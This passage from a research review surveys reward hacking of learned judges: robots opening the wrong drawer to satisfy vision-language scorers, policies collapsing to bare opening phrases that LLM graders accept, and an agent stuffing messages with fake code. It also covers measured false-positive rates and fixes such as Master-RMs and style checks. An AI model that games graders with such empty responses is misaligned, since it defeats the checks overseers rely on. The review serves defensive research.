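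Nonsensical goals made up about a sixth of the suggestions but almost a third of the rewards. Part of the increase occurs because the agent can rarely achieve the goals in the last two rows. Removing those rows alone would raise the nonsensical share to about 20%. The rest of the increase is probably because nonsensical goals are easy to achieve. To mine grass, for example, the agent only has to stand in front of some grass and try. With a different prompt, nonsensical goals earned 54.8% of the rewards, although the agent explored about as well as before.

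*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a related effect in text games, where most of the five recent language models tested hacked the reward more often as the games got harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced the hacking but didn't eliminate it. When a model kept a memory from one game to the next, it tended to keep hacking once it had started. The models were already trained, so these experiments don't show what an agent would learn from a judge's preferences.

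### Captions that look right when the goal is unmet

A caption can match the goal even when the agent hasn't achieved it. Crafter's captioning program described the action the agent chose, not its result. An agent that tried to mine stone without a pickaxe therefore got the caption "mine stone" and the reward, even though the stone stayed where it was. Du and colleagues report that this happened occasionally, and that goals that were wrong for the situation accounted for only 1.1% of rewards. They don't show that the agent learned to do this on purpose, and it had little to gain because of the limit of one reward per game.

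The fault here was in the caption. The language model's suggested goal was a mistake, but the model did not check the result, and a better text-matching program would still have found a perfect match. Du and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated house with misplaced objects. There they based the captions on where the objects actually were, so an agent could not earn the reward for putting a lamp on a table merely by attempting it.

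The researchers also tried a captioning model trained on 847 human descriptions and 900 artificial ones. This introduced a different error, in which the system matched a correct caption to the wrong achievement. When the agent chopped a tree, for example, it was also likely to get credit for chopping grass, because the two phrases share a word. The system also missed an average of 11% of real achievements. It missed every case of chopping grass, because people had described the result, collecting a sapling, instead of the action.

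ELLM still performed fairly well with these captions. But Du and colleagues measured the error rates on games played by an expert agent that had not trained on this reward, and so had no incentive to cause errors. An agent that trained on the reward for long enough might learn to cause the mistakes that earn reward more often, though the paper doesn't measure this.

### Judging messages during training

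Zheng and colleagues built a system called ONI that sends messages to the language model while the agent is training, whereas Motif relied on judgments made in advance. In ONI's simplest version, the model labels each message as helpful or unhelpful, and the system stores the labels in a table. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a helpful message, divided by the same count as in Motif, and nothing for an unhelpful or unlabeled one. Another version trains a small network on the labels so that it can also score new messages.

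The language model labels messages more slowly than the game produces them. One graphics processor running the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 labeled about 810,000 messages during two billion steps of play, about one for every 2,500 steps. These labels were enough for the version with a trained network to match Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it did somewhat worse. It also didn't need the billion steps of earlier play that Motif needed for its data.

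ONI continues to collect judgments during training, but this protects less against exploitation than the new comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected from people. The simpler versions of ONI label each message only once, so if the language model wrongly calls a message helpful, the agent can produce it in every later game without the message being judged again. The same label applies even if the agent finds a new way to cause the message. People watching video clips could notice a new trick, but a model reading "The door opens" for the second time would have no more information than it had the first time.

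ONI's prompt also included a questionable judgment. Zheng and colleagues gave the model some labeled examples, including "You hear someone counting money", which they described as extremely helpful because it suggests that gold is nearby. But the sound means only that there is gold somewhere on the level, usually in a closed vault, not that the agent has moved closer to it. The game plays the sound at random, so an agent could earn this reward by waiting. There is no evidence that ONI's agents did so, but the paper doesn't examine how they earned their rewards in that much detail.

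### Showing the judge more than the message

The main problem with judging single messages is that they leave out the context of the game, as one of Llama 2's answers in the Motif paper shows. Asked to compare an empty message with "It's solid stone", Llama 2 gave no preference and answered that a description of the surroundings, the inventory and the current floor would be more useful.

Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *MaestroMotif*, later gave the judge some of this information. They wanted to train separate skills, such as exploring a level, going down stairs or trading with shopkeepers, and found in early tests that messages alone provided too little context for rewards this specific. They added the character's dungeon level and experience level, and showed the judge how the situation had changed over the last 100 steps. With these additions, the judge can tell whether the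 character has gone down a level, whatever the latest message is.

The resulting agent reached the Oracle's level in 29% of games, compared with 2% for an agent trained with the original Motif method on that task. Much of the improvement may have come from other changes, since the new system also split the game into skills and used a program written by a language model to switch between them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the extra context helped, or whether it prevented any exploitation. The extra context also leaves out some of what the agent did. The dungeon level would show the judge that an agent had never left the first floor, but not that it had pressed the key to open a door and then canceled.

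## Robots that look successful to a vision-language model

A camera image shows more of a scene than a NetHack message, which reports a single event, so researchers who train robots often use a vision-language model as the judge. The model receives an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and a few frames from a video of the robot's attempt. It converts the frames into lists of numbers, processes them together with the words of the instruction, and answers a question about whether the robot has done the task.

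The simplest answer is a single character, 1 for success or 0 for failure. Other judges estimate progress. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model for this purpose in *RoboReward*. It rates the end of an attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Averaging the five ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, gives a finer score. If it assigns 10% to a 3, 30% to a 4 and 60% to a 5, the expected rating is 4.5. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 turns this into a reward of 0.875.

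The judge's estimate is the robot's perceived success. Its true success has to be measured separately, such as from the simulator's record of where each object is or by a person watching the robot. Training can raise perceived success alone if the judge scores some failures higher than others. Suppose a robot learning to open a drawer usually waves its gripper in empty space, which scores 0.1, but sometimes holds it in front of the handle, which scores 0.6. A policy that always holds the gripper there gets six times as much reward as one that always waves it, without opening the drawer.

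### Opening the wrong drawer

Perceived success can also mislead when the robot really is improving. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open, and as a wrong-object failure if it did not but the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

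The robot used a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into movements by removing the noise in steps. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then trained it with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The main judge was Robometer, a vision-language model made for scoring robot videos. It received eight frames and estimated the probability of success at the last one. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the policy on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested each trained policy on the same 512 starting conditions and classified the results using the simulator's records, which the judges never received.

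| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with any of the three rewards from vision-language models made the robot open the wrong drawer much more often, while training with the true reward barely changed how often it did so. Anyone who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. The published recipe gives a reward for estimated progress at every step and treats the task as finished once Robometer's success probability exceeds 60%. On a separate set of attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of real successes.

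In another set of runs, starting from a different policy, the researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training with Robometer. Of the attempts that had failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Training mostly replaced aimless attempts with attempts that opened a drawer, often the wrong one.

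The same behavior appeared on a physical robot. The researchers ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm and cabinet without further training, with 120 attempts for each kind of reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% for the policies trained with Robometer, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the true reward. The 14.2-point gap between Robometer and the true reward is uncertain (95% interval about 4 to 25 points), but it is in the same direction as in simulation.

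Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the true reward includes. If only the middle drawer matters, the policy improved. If opening another drawer does harm, as it might in a kitchen or a pharmacy, about half of the change made the policy worse.

The success rate did fall in a more restricted experiment, where the researchers froze the diffusion policy and trained only a small selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy to start from. In one run with GRPO, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

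### Why the judge's accuracy gave no warning

Robometer had seemed accurate before training. A common test takes one success and one failure at random and checks whether the judge gives the success a higher score. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer did so 85.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. Compared with those, successes scored higher just 53.9% of the time, and compared with the other 352 failures, 91.4% of the time. The overall result is a weighted average:

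(72/424) × 53.9% + (352/424) × 91.4% = 85.0%

Most failures were easy to recognize, so the judge looked accurate overall even though it was nearly guessing on the rest. Training then changed the mix of attempts. Luo and colleagues explain the change with a known result about policies that maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The best such policy multiplies each attempt's original probability by exp(r/k), where r is the attempt's reward and k is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

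The table applies this formula with k = 0.5, using Robometer's average score for each kind of attempt. This is a simplification because scores vary between real attempts of the same kind.

| Result of attempt | Share before | Average score | exp(r/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.4% |

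Successes and wrong-drawer attempts both become more common because both score well above the overall average of 0.32. A policy can therefore learn to produce more wrong-object failures even when the judge scores successes higher.

The researchers also tested whether Robometer used the instruction by rescoring the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, videos in which the robot had opened the top drawer should have scored highest, but they averaged 0.60, while videos in which it had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75. Robometer could detect that the task involved opening a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction meant. The videos showed which drawer had moved, so the error was in Robometer's interpretation.

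### When accuracy on recorded videos does help

Lee and colleagues found that robots trained with more accurate judges usually succeed more often. On three simulated tasks, they trained robots using versions of a judge from different stages of its own training. The versions' accuracy on recorded attempts correlated strongly with the robots' success rates (r = 0.83).

The researchers then built RoboReward for real robots. Most collections of robot videos show successes, so they created failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it did not satisfy, or by cutting the video short. The training set contained about 45,000 examples. On a test set of 2,831 attempts with ratings checked by people, the larger version of RoboReward was wrong by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics.

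This ranking matched the results of reinforcement learning on a physical arm. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts.

| Source of reward | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Lee and colleagues attribute some of the remaining gap between RoboReward and a person to errors in the model's judgments. In the task of putting a toy on a towel, such an error could be subtle, because from some angles a toy held above the towel looks much like one lying on it. If a judge gave full marks for holding the toy there, the policy would earn no extra reward for putting it down.

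These results are compatible with the drawer experiment, because Lee and colleagues measured how often robots succeeded, and success also rose when Luo and colleagues used RoboReward as the judge. Wrong-object failures rose more, but the success rate doesn't show this. RoboReward had given the starting policy's successes and its wrong-drawer attempts the same average reward, 0.95. Its training on mismatched instructions should have taught it to tell the two apart, but evidently did not carry over to the simulated cabinet.

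A judge's accuracy on recorded videos is a reasonable guide to whether it can teach a task at all, but it poorly predicts which mistakes the policy will learn. Training can make a rare mistake common, and a new policy may discover behavior that never appears in recordings of people or earlier policies.

### Testing and repairing the reward before training

Luo and colleagues propose a test in which researchers run the starting policy, label each attempt, and have the judge score it. They then compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts these failures could replace. If the wrong-object failures score higher, training will probably make them more common. The test needs at most a few hundred labeled attempts, while a single training run produces 5,040.

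It was correct in all nine simulated studies in which the researchers tried it, and in seven they made the prediction before training. The most informative cases come from a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a second cube. The starting policy chose between the cubes mainly by position, so stacking the wrong cube usually meant not stacking the right one. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there.

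The test predicted that training would go wrong when the wrong cube was in the favored position and almost the same color as the right one. In that setup, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the two cubes and trained again from the same starting policy, the share fell from 18% to zero, and the robot learned the task well. Both runs used the same judge and instruction, so whether these were safe depended on what the policy tended to do.

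To repair the reward, the researchers changed the images that Robometer scored. After each attempt, their program restored the simulator to the moment of each frame, moved every object that the instruction did not name back to its original position, and rendered the frame again. In the new images, a robot that had opened the upper drawer no longer appeared to have opened anything. The average score for such attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed.

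Policies trained on the new pictures did about as well as those trained on the true reward. Their success rate rose 14.1 points from the start, while their rate of wrong-object failures rose only 1.9 points. On the physical robot, they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts. In the stacking setup that had gone wrong, they never stacked the wrong cube in testing, and their success rate rose from 19% to 82%.

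Two simpler fixes failed. The first subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction, which ranked wrong-drawer attempts above successes. The second gave no reward when any other object moved by more than a millimeter, which penalized good attempts too, since 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer. Training with this rule cut successes to 25.

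The successful repair requires a simulator, because putting a drawer back in a recorded video of a real room would mean editing the images. The program also has to know which objects the instruction names. The repair removes only the credit for moving other objects, so it would not help with a robot that merely appears to grasp the right one.

### A reward that rose without a single success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, a task called Assemble-Nut. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3-VL, gave a reward of 1 or 0 after every step. Over five training runs, the reward from the judge climbed, but the robot never completed the task.

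The researchers measured the judge's errors on short clips made by cutting off three successful demonstrations at every possible step. The judge accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished and only 0.6% of those in which it was complete. The analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts that a judge more likely to reward an unfinished task than a finished one makes a policy worse, though they studied random errors and a different training algorithm.

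These attempts lasted up to 100 steps, with a verdict after each step. At a false-positive rate of 5.3%, a robot that never finished the task would receive about five undeserved rewards per attempt. It could then learn to return to whatever position had produced them.

Gumbsch and colleagues try to prevent this by rewriting the instruction before training starts. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, a demonstration with correct labels, the judge's error rates, and some examples of its mistakes. It proposes a new instruction, and the program keeps the proposal if it improves this score:

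score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The program repeats this 100 times. The small weight of 0.01 means that avoiding false positives matters far more than recognizing every success.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after | Finished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put nut on peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Put can in container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
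| Pull box with stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Put square nut on square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The new instructions removed every false positive on these clips, but with the square nut they also reduced the share of completed tasks that the judge recognized from a third to one in fifteen. The chosen instruction scored 1.0007, only slightly above the 1.00 that an instruction would score if it made the judge reject everything. The researchers ran ten separate searches for each task because a search that reached a reject-everything instruction rarely moved away from it.

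Even so, robots generally learned better with the rewritten instructions. When a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction, and similar to that of a policy trained with a hand-written position check. The judge gave only one verdict per attempt in these experiments, at the end, so they don't show whether the new wording alone would have stopped the exploitation in the nut task, where the judge scored every step.

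Some of the instructions also describe the demonstrations more than the task. One calls a blue stick red, apparently because the judge identified it as red in the images. Another, for closing a box with its lid, also requires the box to be off the table. A policy could learn to satisfy these cues instead of the original request. The measured false-positive rate of zero does not rule this out, because the clips came from successful demonstrations and showed unfinished tasks but not the mistakes of a half-trained robot.

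### False success and signals too weak to learn from

A robot can also fail because the judge gives it too little reward to learn from. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) distinguished this from reward hacking on 40 tasks, most of them simulated. The robots started with random movements and learned without demonstrations or true rewards. For each task, the paper compared the highest progress the judge estimated with the highest true reward the robot earned. High estimated progress with low true reward indicated reward hacking. If both were low, the judge's signal was too weak.

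Their own judge, SOLE-R1, is a version of Qwen3-VL trained to track a robot's progress. At each step it receives the goal, the first frame, several recent frames and its previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. Robots trained with it reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with seven when GPT-5 was the judge and five when Gemini was.

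Robots trained with GPT-5 or Gemini mostly failed by finding behavior that the judge wrongly scored as success. When robots trained with SOLE-R1 failed, the judge usually scored them as unsuccessful, but its scores were too flat or noisy to guide improvement. Perceived success is measured by the highest estimate in an attempt, so a single misjudged frame can raise it. But a policy can exploit the judge with only a few such frames if it can produce them reliably.

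The researchers then reviewed 100 attempts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause.

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Object's state unclear from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Saw success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
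| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The first three errors recurred with every judge. A robot may press a button or release a latch between two frames, so no frame shows it. The gripper may block the view of whether it is holding an object. And a gripper near a handle looks like progress even if the robot never pulls the handle. The first two errors come largely from missing evidence, and more frames or another camera could reduce them. The third is the judge's mistake when the frames show that the handle has not moved.

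The most common error by GPT-5 and Gemini was reporting success that the images contradicted, which is also the error a policy can best exploit. The models sometimes treated a blocked view as proof that the robot had lifted an object, or closeness to an object as proof that the robot had grasped it. OpenAI's human evaluators had made a similar mistake about a robot's grasp.

The researchers removed parts of SOLE-R1's training to find out what made it harder to fool. Without videos of realistic failures, it overrated robots that were merely close to the goal, and reward hacking increased. Removing general spatial reasoning exercises had a similar effect. Removing the written explanations mainly weakened the signal. Gumbsch and colleagues, by contrast, got worse policies when they asked an ordinary Qwen3-VL to explain its verdicts. The difference may be that SOLE-R1 was trained on more than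 a million explanations of robot videos.

SOLE-R1's caution has the same drawback as the rewritten instructions. A judge that withholds credit when the view is unclear is harder to exploit, but it also fails to reward a robot that has just grasped an object for the first time.

### Asking for a verdict only on the clearest frame

Another approach is to use the model less often, and only for questions it can answer well. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that vision-language models are better at recognizing success than at measuring progress. Its tests on closing a faucet suggest that the model's accuracy depends heavily on which pictures it receives. The model was right every time when it also received pictures of the starting scene and the finished task, but only 42% of the time without them. In another test, it made no errors when the robot arm was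 in about the same position as in an expert's video, but it recognized only 20% of successes when the arm was elsewhere.

The system they built from these findings, VLMeg, works as follows:

1. Before each attempt, a video generator that has trained on three to five expert videos produces a video of the task succeeding from the current starting scene.
2. During the attempt, a small network compares each camera frame with the last part of the generated video. If no frame is similar enough, the attempt gets no success reward and the judge is not called.
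3. Otherwise, the system selects the most similar frame. The judge, GPT-5.5, compares it with the starting scene and the end of the generated video, and answers 1 or 0.
4. The robot receives this verdict, multiplied by 10, plus a smaller reward at each step for following the generated video.

Selecting frames this way made the judge's verdicts more accurate than always showing it the last frame, and required fewer calls to the judge. The robots also succeeded more often. On 12 simulated tasks, VLMeg did better than five other systems, including RoboReward and Robometer. The comparison favors VLMeg somewhat, because only one of the other systems also trained on the expert videos. In three tasks on a physical robot, where people could step in to help, success rates rose and the robot needed less help.

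The judge and the extra reward compensate for each other's weaknesses. A robot trained on the extra reward alone could score highly by copying the expert's arm movements without moving the object, but successes were too rare for it to learn efficiently from the judge alone. Lee and colleagues had also found that robots learned more slowly from a model's yes-or-no verdicts than from its progress scores.

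The evidence that VLMeg reduces reward hacking is indirect, because Liu and colleagues did not compare perceived success with true success. A policy has fewer errors to exploit when the judge gives fewer and more accurate verdicts. But the system always shows the judge the frame that looks most like success, so a robot needs to look successful only once per attempt. A lid that rests on a pot for a moment and then slides off could still earn the full reward.

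## Answers without content that a checking model accepts

Policies have earned high rewards with text that contains no answer, even when the judge's prompt included the correct answer. A judge that grades mathematics or science questions this way only has to compare the policy's answer with the reference and reply yes or no. This seems easier than deciding from pictures whether a robot has finished a task, and it seems hard to exploit because a wrong answer should never match the correct one.

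### A policy that stopped after its opening phrase

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions using REINFORCE, an algorithm related to PPO but older and simpler. The judge, a much larger model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the policy's response and the reference answer. The policy received a reward of 1 if the judge answered yes and 0 if it answered no.

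During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (short words or parts of longer ones). The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases, its whole response was the same short heading for a line of reasoning, with no reasoning after it. Nearly all the other responses were statements that it would solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

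Step-by-step solutions often begin with such phrases, so the policy only had to stop early. The opening phrase alone earned a reward on almost any question, including questions the policy could not solve. If the policy could solve half of the questions, for example, switching to the opening phrase would raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.9.

The researchers did include a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, with a weight of 0.01. For a policy that always gives the same response, the drift is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the starting policy gives that response. Even if p were one in a million, the penalty would be only

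0.01 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.14

This is much less than the 0.4 gain in the example. The calculation ignores the rescaling that the researchers applied to the rewards, but it shows why a penalty of this size might not prevent a collapse.

### How often judges accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether other judges had the same weakness. They wrote ten responses without content. Four were blanks or single punctuation marks, and six were opening phrases or headings in several languages. They paired each response with the questions in five test sets, which ranged from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics and general science, and counted every acceptance as a false positive.

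The table also shows each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of how well judges grade answers.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one test set | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
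| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were about equally accurate on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty responses more than four times as often. A judge's accuracy on real attempts at an answer is therefore of little use in predicting how it treats a response that makes no attempt.

General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, accepted fewer than 10% of empty responses overall, but it accepted one opening phrase on 87% of the olympiad problems.

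Larger judges did not consistently accept fewer empty responses. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts agreed with people's only slightly more often than chance. The false-positive rate rose in the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Some newer judges do much better. Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of empty or manipulative response on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model from 2026, accepted essentially only one kind.

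### Why the reference answer did not help

Zhao and colleagues instructed the general-purpose judges in their tests to compare only the final answers, and to reply no if the solution was unclear or incomplete. An opening phrase has no final answer, so the judges made an error when they accepted one, despite having the instructions and information they needed to reject it.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this. Such a judge would accept any response from the policy whenever its own solution agreed with the reference. As a partial test, the researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. The table shows the average false-positive rates for Qwen2.5-72B.

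| Test set | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school arithmetic | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| High-school mathematics | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Questions from many subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| Open-ended reasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% |

Seeing the question clearly contributed to the judge's error, but the judge was probably not solving the problems. It replied with a single word, and a model of its kind could rarely solve olympiad problems without writing out its reasoning, yet it accepted one heading on 90.9% of them. It may instead have checked whether the reference looked like a plausible answer to the question, which is much easier but also requires the question. Neither explanation accounts for the open-ended questions, where the judge still accepted half of the empty responses.

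Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out of the judge's prompt when judging mathematics. For open-ended questions, though, a judge often needs the question to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help, since it lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

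### Retraining the judge

Blocking the known phrases would not be enough, because similar phrases also work. Zhao and colleagues took three of their English phrases and searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for others close in meaning. GPT-4o accepted one of the new phrases as an answer to half of the grade-school problems.

The researchers therefore trained new judges, called Master-RMs, to reject this kind of response in general. They started with 160,000 graded responses that another team had used to train a judge. They then had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled it incorrect. These sentences typically restated the problem or announced a plan. None of the ten test responses appeared among them. The researchers fine-tuned the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on all 180,000 examples.

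| Judge with 7 billion parameters | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Trained on the original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

Most of the improvement came before the researchers added the first sentences, although some of it may be due to the trained judges' different prompt. The added examples removed most of the remaining false positives with almost no loss of accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that the policy had exploited, labeled the original examples. The trained judges seem to share little of its weakness, probably because those examples were mostly real attempts at an answer.

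Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy with a Master-RM as its judge. Gupta and Joshi point out that this repair has been tested only on fixed responses, and that a policy in training can try far more than ten responses. They describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues tested a similar repair during training. With the original judge, the policy collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly into giving empty outputs. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge to reject short strings that it had wrongly accepted. This prevented every such collapse and cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. But when they searched again, they found new strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

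### A more accurate judge that a policy exploited

Training a judge can also make it easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using GRPO and a two-stage check in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Rules first compared the policy's answer with the reference. If the rules rejected the answer, a language model checked whether it was correct but written in an unusual form. An empty answer always fails the rules, so the language model alone determines whether it earns a reward.

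The researchers compared two language models as judges: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose reasoning model, and a copy that they had fine-tuned on about 20,000 of the model's own written judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts. The first two rows of the table show how the judges performed on answers that the rules had rejected.

| Measure | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
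|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted answers that were correct | 68% | 73% |
| Share of correct answers accepted | 49% | 62% |
| Policy's best average score on six mathematics tests | 57.3 | 55.6 |

The policy trained with the rules alone scored 55.0, so fine-tuning the judge removed most of the benefit of having one. To find out why, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 questions at each stage of training, as a reference. After about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned judge jumped, and GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge had learned to answer with a single character or a long run of meaningless text. The table gives each policy's best score, so it doesn't show the later collapse.

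The same thing happened on a second set of mathematics problems and on general science questions. On the science questions, the rewards began to diverge after about 200 steps. The resulting policy scored 35.9% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% for a policy trained with the rules alone.

The policy did not exploit the original judge in these experiments, but that judge was still vulnerable. When Huang and colleagues tested both judges on fixed examples, the original accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols, and the fine-tuned version accepted 29.5%. The fine-tuned judge did better on meaningless text, accepting 10.6% compared with the original's 20.8%, even though meaningless text was one of the two tricks the policy used against it.

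These figures are averages over several strings of each kind, so they can hide a single string that a judge accepts far more often. Lyu and colleagues measured individual strings and found one symbol that the fine-tuned judge accepted on 63% of problems and the original judge on 13%. They also repeated the comparison using policies first trained to produce such responses occasionally. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one.

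Part of the difference between the judges may come from their prompts rather than from fine-tuning. In their tests on fixed examples, Huang and colleagues gave the original judge only the two answers and told it to reject nonsense such as random strings. The fine-tuned judge's prompt also included the question, and including the question made false positives more common in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Lyu and colleagues gave each judge its usual prompt, so their comparison does not rule out an effect of the prompts.

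A third judge, xVerify, resisted exploitation. It outputs a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the responses in each of six main categories of trick. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

Huang and colleagues suggest that judges that give only a verdict are safer because they write no reasoning that a misleading answer could influence. But the format alone is not enough, since the Qwen2.5-72B judge that accepted two-thirds of empty responses also replied with only a yes or no. Both xVerify and the Master-RMs were trained on graded examples to give direct verdicts, and this training may matter as much as the format.

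### An agent that sent code instead of an answer

A similar problem arose with an agent that uses tools. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA2*, describe a benchmark that simulates a phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a shopping app. The agent receives a request from the user and carries it out by calling the apps' tools. For each task, people have recorded the necessary write actions, which are actions that change something, such as sending an email or adding a calendar event. A program called the ARE Verifier compares the agent's write actions with this record:

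1. It checks that the agent used the same tools the same number of times.
2. It compares details that have to be exact, such as which email the agent replied to.
3. A language model decides whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent to the recorded text.
4. It checks that the agent took the actions in a valid order and, for some tasks, at the right time.

The agent succeeds only if every recorded action has a match. In information-search tasks, however, the only write action is the message that gives the user the answer, so the checks on tools, order and timing do little. The result depends almost entirely on the language model's comparison of two messages.

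When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to exploit it on these tasks by filling its messages with increasingly complex code-like text. In their example, the agent had to find the contact with whom the user had the most scheduled events. Its message announced a result and continued with nested conditions for counting events, but never named anyone. The text looked like part of a program for finding the answer, but nothing ran it. The judge still accepted the message, and the researchers explain that the code overwhelmed the judge.

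They fixed the problem by adding a general style check, the same for every task. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper about the software behind the benchmark, calls it a check for the "global sanity" of the agent's messages. In later experiments, the check stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking. It probably works because it applies to the message itself, regardless of the recorded answer. It would not detect a clear, well-written message that names the wrong person, so the comparison with the recorded answer is still necessary.

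Froger and colleagues give no figures for how often the exploit worked, but they measured the verifier's accuracy on 450 attempts that people had graded. Of the attempts it accepted, 99% were successful, compared with 53% for a language model that received all the agent's actions and all the criteria in a single prompt. Splitting the task into small checks made the verdicts more accurate. However, none of the attempts came from an agent trained on this verifier's reward, so the 99% figure is weak evidence of how well the verifier would resist such an agent.

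### Checking that there is an answer

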